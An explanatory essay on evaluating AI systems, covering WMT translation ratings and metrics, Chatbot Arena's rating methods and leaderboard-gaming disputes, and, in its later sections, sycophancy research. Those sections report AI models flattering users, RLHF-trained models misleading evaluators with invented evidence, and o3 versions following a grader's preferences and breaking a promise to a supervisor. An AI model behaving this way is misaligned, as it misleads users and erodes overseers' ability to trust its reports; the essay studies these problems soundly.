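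The raters were more reliable in some languages than in others. When all raters for a language scored the same passages, their scores correlated at 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. A translation researcher who looked at the Serbian ratings found that raters had missed non-existent words and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher re-rated 40 documents and still placed Gemini above the human translation. The researcher also marked passages of unusually natural, idiomatic Serbian, which ESA does not credit separately. These made up 5.7 percent of the words from GemTrans, a system in the middle of the official ranking, but only about 3.5 percent of Gemini's.

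Expertise still affects how many errors raters find. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked translations that WMT's raters had already marked. The translators caught 90 percent of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had caught only 21 percent of the errors that the translators marked. These figures alone don't prove that the extra errors were real, because someone who highlighted almost every phrase would produce the same imbalance. But a separate group using ESA found 52 percent of the errors that the translators marked, and two automatic error detectors found between 33 and 44 percent, which suggests that WMT's raters had missed many errors.

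Raters' judgments also depend on how the translations are shown. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators several Japanese versions of the same English document side by side. With three versions on the screen, the time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. A translation scored very slightly lower when a stronger one appeared next to it.

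That experiment reused texts from WMT's 2025 English-Japanese test but reversed the ranking of Gemini and the human translation. WMT's official raters scored the human translation 3.4 points above Gemini. Zouhar and colleagues' raters scored Gemini higher in all four formats tried, by 1.4 to 4.9 points. The smaller experiment used 97 passages and left out fiction, so the choice of texts may explain part of the reversal. The different raters and instructions may explain the rest.

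WMT moved to side-by-side rating in 2026, and Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The organisers also changed which systems people rate. In 2025 they used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per language pair, so people might never rate a system that the metrics underrated. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned human ratings for every system except obvious outliers, with raters seeing fewer and fewer samples from the weaker ones.

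### How well automatic metrics agree with people

Developers still need automatic metrics for everyday work. Many of the newer ones, such as COMET-22, are neural networks trained on past human ratings. Others use a general-purpose language model to grade the translation. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics with the 2025 human ratings. Their main measure for ranking systems is 1 when a metric and the raters agree completely about which of two systems is better and how certain that is. GPT-4.1, grading without a reference translation, scored 0.85, while BLEU scored 0.77 and COMET-22 scored 0.71. A control metric that used only the source text, without the translations, scored 0.51.

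BLEU beat the newer COMET-22 partly because of Goodhart's law. Some developers train their systems to raise COMET scores, and COMET then overrates those systems. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems likely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.77 and BLEU did not change, probably because few developers still train systems to raise BLEU scores.

Shy-hunyuan-MT shows how large the distortion can be. It came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair that people later rated except Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it using two metrics, one of them closely related to a metric in the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select their output. Human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT between 8th and 12th for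 Japanese. For Egyptian Arabic they gave it 3.2 points out of 100, against 77 for GPT-4.1. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error the metrics largely failed to detect.

Metrics are even weaker at judging single passages. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 on a measure of agreement with the raters, slightly below the 0.494 of a control metric that used only the translation. BLEU scored 0.543, and a few other metrics that compare the output with a reference did better. This was surprising because trained metrics had led for several years, and Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain it. They suggest that the longer, harder texts and the wider range of languages may have contributed.

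Small gains in a metric mean less than researchers have often assumed. Many have treated half a BLEU point as a meaningful improvement. In the 2025 data, the difference in BLEU had to reach 0.87 points for 80 percent confidence that it was statistically significant, and 3 points for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference.

References have also changed. WMT supplied machine translations as references for its 2026 metrics task, after people had corrected them or a program had selected them. A metric that compares a system's output with such a reference partly measures how closely that output resembles another system's.

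### When the texts become too easy

By 2024 the leading systems were close to the top of the scale. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that the best system for each language in WMT's 2024 test almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top systems made hardly any errors when translating from English into Spanish. Raters can't tell good systems apart on texts that all the systems translate well.

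For 2025 the organisers used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They kept the documents predicted to be translated worst and discarded garbled ones by hand. As in 2024, the test also included speech, which systems could translate from error-prone automatic transcripts. Even the best system for a language often scored below 90 on a passage, although for most passages at least one system scored above 90. The prediction model was trained on past WMT ratings, mostly of machine output, so it probably chose texts that are hard for machines in particular. This makes it more notable that human translations seldom reached the top group.

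Fiction received the highest scores, but machines may not translate it best. The organisers had too few stories to select the hard ones, and Kocmi and colleagues note that a translation without marked errors can still lose the author's voice.

Changing the texts every year makes it harder to measure progress. If the best score falls from 95 to 88, the systems may be worse or the texts may be harder. Running the same system on both tests helps to separate these explanations. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, did this with one strong system and human raters. For widely spoken languages with plenty of training data, the 2024 test was nearly solved, while the 2026 test was much harder. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of ratings came from different months and partly different raters, with different descriptions of the points on the scale.

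## Ranking chatbots by users' votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing chatbots where anyone can ask the question and judge the answers, whereas at WMT the organisers choose the texts and recruit the raters. LMSYS, the research group behind the open chatbot Vicuna, launched the site in late April 2023. According to the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the group did so because people bring chatbots open-ended problems and it is very difficult to write a program that grades the answers.

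A user types a prompt and gets answers from two randomly chosen models, shown side by side with the models' names hidden. The user can keep chatting with both before voting for the better one or calling a tie. Arena reveals the names only after the vote and ignores any votes cast once they are visible. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model and publishes the ranking.

Vicuna led the first ranking, which covered nine models and 4,700 votes. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. On November 22, 2026, its main text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,512 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507. None of the top fifteen came from OpenAI. Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version ranked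 393rd.

### From votes to ratings

The Arena first used a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A is rated R_A and B is rated R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E_A is 1/1.56, or 0.64. A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64 percent of votes, if a tie counts as half a win. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over the runner-up means winning 51 percent. The 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026 means that the first-place model wins 55 percent against the fifteenth.

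After each game, Elo's rule moves the rating towards the result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the rating changes. The Arena used a K of 4, according to the blog post *you dont know lmsys*. In the example, A would gain 1.44 points by winning and lose 2.56 by losing. If A does win 64 percent of the time, the gains and losses cancel out and its rating stays the same on average.

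With this rule, the order of the games affects the ratings. If two models start at 1,000 and each beats the other once, with K raised to 32 to make the effect visible, the winner of the first game rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. The first winner is now the favourite, so it loses 17.5 points in the second game and ends at 998.5, three points behind a model with the same record. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that the ratings shifted substantially when the Arena's team replayed its real votes in reverse order.

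Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline. A language model usually stays the same until its developer replaces it, and the Arena keeps every vote, so it doesn't need to update ratings game by game. LMSYS at first dealt with the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses all the votes at once, and described the change in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), its second post with that main title.

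The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If we write each strength as 10^(R/400), this becomes Elo's formula for the expected score, so a 100-point lead means the same as before. (Item response theory uses a similar formula, with a test question in place of the second competitor.) The difference is in how the ratings are found. A program looks for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, it maximises

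log L = Σ wᵢⱼ × log(πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of models. With only two models and 64 wins for A in 100 votes, the maximum is where A's chance of winning is exactly 0.64, which puts A 100 points ahead. The order of the votes makes no difference.

The model can also compare chatbots that have never been matched directly. Suppose A beat B in 60 of 100 votes and B beat C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case, and the model multiplies them, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of the time. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed to rank hundreds of chatbots, but it assumes that a chatbot's strength doesn't depend on its opponent.

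The Arena estimated the uncertainty in its ratings by refitting them on many random samples of its votes and measuring how much they varied. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals with much less computing. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) write that a rating fitted on all votes together converges to the true value, if there is one, while a rating updated after each vote does not.

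The Bradley-Terry model assumes that competitors don't change, so LMSYS had to separate two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had been treating as one. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 points and its June replacement 1,152. Users may have preferred the older version, or the scores may have differed because the older version, which the Arena had retired in late June, had faced different opponents and possibly different users. LMSYS put it back, and it was still doing well after about 1,000 new votes.

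### What a rating depends on

Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions. A model with 1,500 points should win about 95 percent of votes against a model with 1,000, but it is not one and a half times as good, because the scale has no true zero. A rating also does not show whether a model's answers are good, since voters can prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers.

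Equal differences on the scale mean equal odds of winning, but those odds depend on what people ask. Suppose one model wins 80 percent of votes against a rival on hard prompts, while votes on easy prompts split evenly because voters can't tell the two apart. If half the prompts are hard, the first model wins 65 percent overall and leads by about 108 points. If only a fifth are hard, the same two models split the votes 56 to 44, and the lead falls to about 42 points.

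The Arena's prompts have changed a great deal. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's own paper, describes them as accurately reflecting real-world use, and was written when most were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that the share in other languages rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Russian went from 1 percent to 15.7 percent by December 2024. The users are disproportionately software developers. A released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer, and a company choosing a chatbot for its insurance customers would want a different mix.

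The model also assumes that a single order exists. Three equal groups of voters are enough to break that assumption:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Students | B | C | A |
| Novelists | C | A | B |

Suppose programmers, novelists and students each cast a third of the votes in every matchup between chatbots A, B and C. Programmers and novelists prefer A to B, so A wins two-thirds of those votes. Programmers and students prefer B to C, and students and novelists prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each voter ranks the three consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry model can only give all three chatbots the same rating and predict a 50 percent chance of winning in every matchup, when one chatbot actually wins 67 percent of the votes in each.

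If programmers make up 40 percent of voters and the other groups 30 percent each, A beats B with 70 percent of votes, B beats C with 70 percent, and C beats A with 60 percent. When every pair meets equally often, the fitted order follows total wins, so A ranks first, B second and C last, even though most voters prefer C to A.

LMSYS wanted the site to rank all models in a unique order. The Bradley-Terry model always produces one, even when voters' preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Comparing the predicted and actual win rates for each pair is a partial check for cycles. LMSYS did this at launch and found that the rates matched fairly well, so large cycles were probably uncommon among the nine models compared. This is only weak evidence about small cycles among today's leading models, where the order depends on a few percentage points.

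### Adjusting for length and formatting

In the summer of 2024, many users were surprised that GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. The team behind the ranking suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with many headings, bold type and lists, so it introduced an adjustment called style control, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).

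Style control adds the style of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model almost as if it were another competitor. For each vote, the program calculates how much the two answers differ in length:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that models process) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The program calculates similar figures for headings, bold type and lists, rescales all four, and fits

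P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Each β is a model's strength in different units, z now holds all four style differences, and γ holds their effects. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of votes against a rival, but only because its answers are longer, and wins 50 percent when the lengths match. The ordinary fit puts it 70 points ahead. The fit with style control gives the two models equal scores and attributes the 70-point gap to length.

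Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for formatting rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, so formatting had partly been standing in for length. Several models changed places in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Length adjusted | Formatting adjusted | Both adjusted |
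|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models had tied for 6th place, and after the adjustment their ranks ranged from 4th to 18th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for 1st and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

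The adjusted ranking doesn't necessarily measure substance. LMSYS pointed out that it had only observed votes and had not varied the style of answers in an experiment. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and better, and the adjustment can then rank the model too low. A busy reader may also have good reason to prefer a list. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emoji and the emotional tone of answers, with the same caveat.

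The Arena has since used this technique for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10 percent of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. The Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit before counting these votes in May.

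### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and publicised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

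The downloadable Maverick ranked 260th in November 2026. Much of its low rank is due to newer models, but it was also eight places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in 2024. Style control could not have prevented the mix-up, because the votes were for a different model from the one the public was getting.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues published their study within weeks of the Llama 4 episode. They combined data from several sources, covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this. They started investigating after Cohere's model seemed to appear in too few comparisons and they learned that some competitors were testing many versions in private.

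A company can privately test an unreleased model by putting it on the site under a code name, then decide whether to release it after seeing the results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. They found no such variants from academic laboratories.

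Testing many variants can raise a score even if all of them are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus a random error, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the chance that any one variant is rated two or more standard errors too high is 2.3 percent. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one is rated that high is 46 percent, and the highest rating will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high.

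The size of this effect in rating points depends on the number of votes. When models are well matched, a model's share of n votes has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, or 0.9 percentage points for 3,000 votes. Near 50 percent, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the standard error is a little over 6 points. The best of 27 equal variants would therefore be rated about 13 points too high with 3,000 votes each, and about 22 points too high with 1,000.

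Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model that reads images to Chatbot Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

### The Arena's reply

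LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for the best of 50, so the Arena's figure is about the right size. A separate note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that an earlier version of the simulation drew scores from a normal curve with an arbitrary spread. The simulation also mixed up luck with real differences between variants. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires scores with a spread of about 27 points, far more than luck would produce after 3,000 votes, so most of that gain would have to come from variants that Arena voters really did prefer.

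The Arena considers it good to find such variants, and according to The Decoder it defended models that adapt to the preferences of millions of people. This defense is fair if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences, but weaker if people read the ranking as a measure of capability. A company can pick the variant with the most pleasing manner, and training on users' approval can produce flattery.

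An extra 11 points can change a model's rank, even though they raise its chance of winning only from 50 percent to less than 52, which no user would notice. In November 2026 the 13th model had 1,496 points, and another 11 would have put it level with the 5th. The Arena was right that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were no evidence of a real difference. But Singh and colleagues' point was that a company allowed to choose between the two scores would choose the higher one.

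New votes remove the error gradually if the private votes still count, and at once if the private votes are discarded. For example, if a variant enters the public ranking with 3,000 private votes and a score 13 points too high by luck, another 9,000 votes reduce the excess to about 3 points. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that companies gain nothing from luck in private tests if the public score uses only new votes.

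But they also showed that a company can benefit without private testing, by entering near-identical models in the public ranking and advertising whichever does best. When they simulated votes using the Arena's ratings from January 1, 2026, some models gained seven places or more from a single extra copy. They propose making each company rank its own models in advance, then capping each model's score at the lowest score among those the company ranked above it. If a company ranks copy 1 ahead of copy 2 and they score 1,480 and 1,500, copy 2 drops to 1,480. The company's best score is then always that of copy 1, so the extra copy can't raise it. A company could still misrank its models to protect one it particularly wants to promote.

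The two sides also disagreed over whether the Arena had been open about private testing, which Singh and colleagues called an unstated policy. The Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024) did describe how companies could test an unreleased model anonymously, but it covered only one model at a time. Explicit permission to test several variants appears in a later version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, and the Arena's reply presented it as a planned addition. The Arena also said that any developer could ask for tests, as far as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, but developers who didn't know they could test many variants were unlikely to have asked to do so.

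### Who gets the votes

Companies also learn from the data they get through the Arena. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model receives, while developers whose models run elsewhere could request only up to 20 percent of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent. On their busiest days, single models from these two companies appeared in 34 percent of comparisons, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3 percent.

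The Arena objected that the paper had put open models at 8.8 percent when the true figure was 40.9 percent. The figures differ largely because they define "open" differently. The May 2025 version of the paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for those with only the weights published, which together come close to the Arena's figure. The Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, which may be sensible for a website but doesn't remove the advantage in data.

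To test how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7 percent with 30 percent Arena data, and 49.9 percent with 70 percent. The gain did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent.

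The Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment can't show a 112 percent gain on the Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with the Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. Model judges also have biases, such as favoring longer answers. The experiment does make it likely that Arena data help with Arena-style prompts. Some prompts even repeat word for word, as 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 did in January 2025.

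### Retired models

The Arena stops showing older models to make room for new ones. It officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. They included 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 or 89 percent of open ones.

Retiring models can distort the ratings because the prompts keep changing. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 was rated when hardly anyone wrote in Russian. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the first kind common at the start and the second common later. One model beat another 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. When they retired one of the four models halfway through, the final order of all four changed. If retirements split the models into groups with no comparisons between them, the Bradley-Terry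 model could not place the groups on a common scale.

The Arena promised to mark retired models clearly but did not answer this argument in its reply. In July 2025 it announced an improved method for giving less weight to comparisons that occur often, and it now claims in its policy that the scores are unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of votes, but it can't supply a retired model's results on prompts that people only started writing after the model left.

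### Rules since 2025

The Arena has tightened several rules. Since September 2025, it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's public release. It also publishes a list of retired models. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score for a model offered early on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the tested one, as Llama 4 did, the Arena removes it from the ranking until it has retested it.

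Companies can still test several variants in private and withdraw any of them without publishing the results. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit on how many variants a company can test at once, such as three. The Arena adopted neither proposal, so readers still can't tell how many variants a company tested to get its score.

The Arena also filters the votes more strictly. In July 2025 it was discarding about 10 percent of them because the same prompts came up too often, and just under 4 percent because users had tried to make the models reveal their names. In September it added a filter for people who seemed to be voting arbitrarily.

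The Arena launched a separate ranking of AI agents in June 2026 for longer work, where a quick vote is less informative. It uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. One signal, "steerability", originally measured only how well a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. The Arena changed the formula in September because models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that made none earned no credit.

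## The GPT-4o update withdrawn for flattery

Users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can give any answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Like a vote on Chatbot Arena, the click usually shows only what the user thought of the answer soon after reading it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, trained partly on these clicks, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively "sycophancy". *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitting that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

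### What OpenAI knew before the release

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the reward signals that the company combines in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that favours high-scoring answers. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things, and the model's behaviour depends on the weight given to each. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the click signal.

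OpenAI then ran the update on benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it, but OpenAI had just trained the model to earn such clicks. Neither the benchmarks nor the A/B test measured sycophancy.

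The third check was a group of experienced staff who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

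OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and base training more on users' long-term satisfaction. The testers were right about this update, but OpenAI did not say how often they had felt similar doubts about updates that turned out well. This one success is therefore limited evidence that their impressions are generally more reliable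 than the tests.

### Approval without correctness

Nobody could calculate how far approval of the GPT-4o update exceeded its quality, because most of what people ask ChatGPT has no answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), describes a controlled test on two tasks that do have answer keys. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

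Collecting human judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, so the team used substitutes to reward the models. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

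People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the evaluators:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
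|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The trained reading models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence than before. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

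The training is seriously disputed, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the commenter is not convinced. The critics do accept, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

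The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about the limits of human evaluation because, whatever went wrong in training, the evaluators approved more answers from models that had hardly improved.

The team could detect this only because they knew the right answers. Suppose a company without an answer key sees approval rise from 63.5 to 75 percent. If its raters approved 80 percent of right answers and 47 percent of wrong ones both before and after the rise, the share of right answers has risen from 50 to 85 percent. But if the raters have started approving 70 percent of wrong answers, the share of right answers is still 50 percent. The company would see the same approval figures in both cases. It could measure its raters' errors on other tasks with known answers, but in this experiment the same evaluators made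 more errors after the model changed, so an error rate measured on an old model might not apply to a new one.

### Why people rate flattery highly

Advice about a quarrel usually has no answer key, but researchers can compare a model's answer with what other people think. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters had. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. The Decoder describes one poster who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

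Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical chatbot. Supportive answers had these effects, in points on seven-point scales:

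| Experiment | Rated quality of the answer | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who got supportive answers also trusted the source more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that looked only at these ratings would choose the flattering chatbot, even though it left people more certain they were right and less willing to apologise.

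The experiments had no neutral condition. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. Nobody had judged who was in the wrong in these real conflicts, so the criticism may have been as undeserved as the praise. Some of the difference in ratings may also come from people disliking the critical chatbot. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery worsened people's judgement, because the forum had found the person at fault in those cases.

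### How training amplifies agreement

Even a moderate preference for agreement can have a large effect once a company trains on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of the training, in which the model ends up giving each answer y with a probability proportional to

π(y) × e^(β × r(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of the answer before training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20 percent of the time, and every answer that agrees has a reward one unit higher than every answer that corrects the user. In the Bradley-Terry model, which developers often use to turn people's choices into rewards, a one-unit difference means raters prefer the agreeing answer 73 percent of the time. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e,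 or about 2.7, so the model agrees 40 percent of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 65 percent of the time.

If raters prefer corrections, the same process makes agreement rarer. To see which happens in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several new replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

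### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, which may differ from what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader was an automated program that scores answers. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to help them.

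To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and the other set reversed these preferences. A model that follows the grader's preferences should switch its quotation marks to match. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

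The largest effect came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time under the same two conditions.

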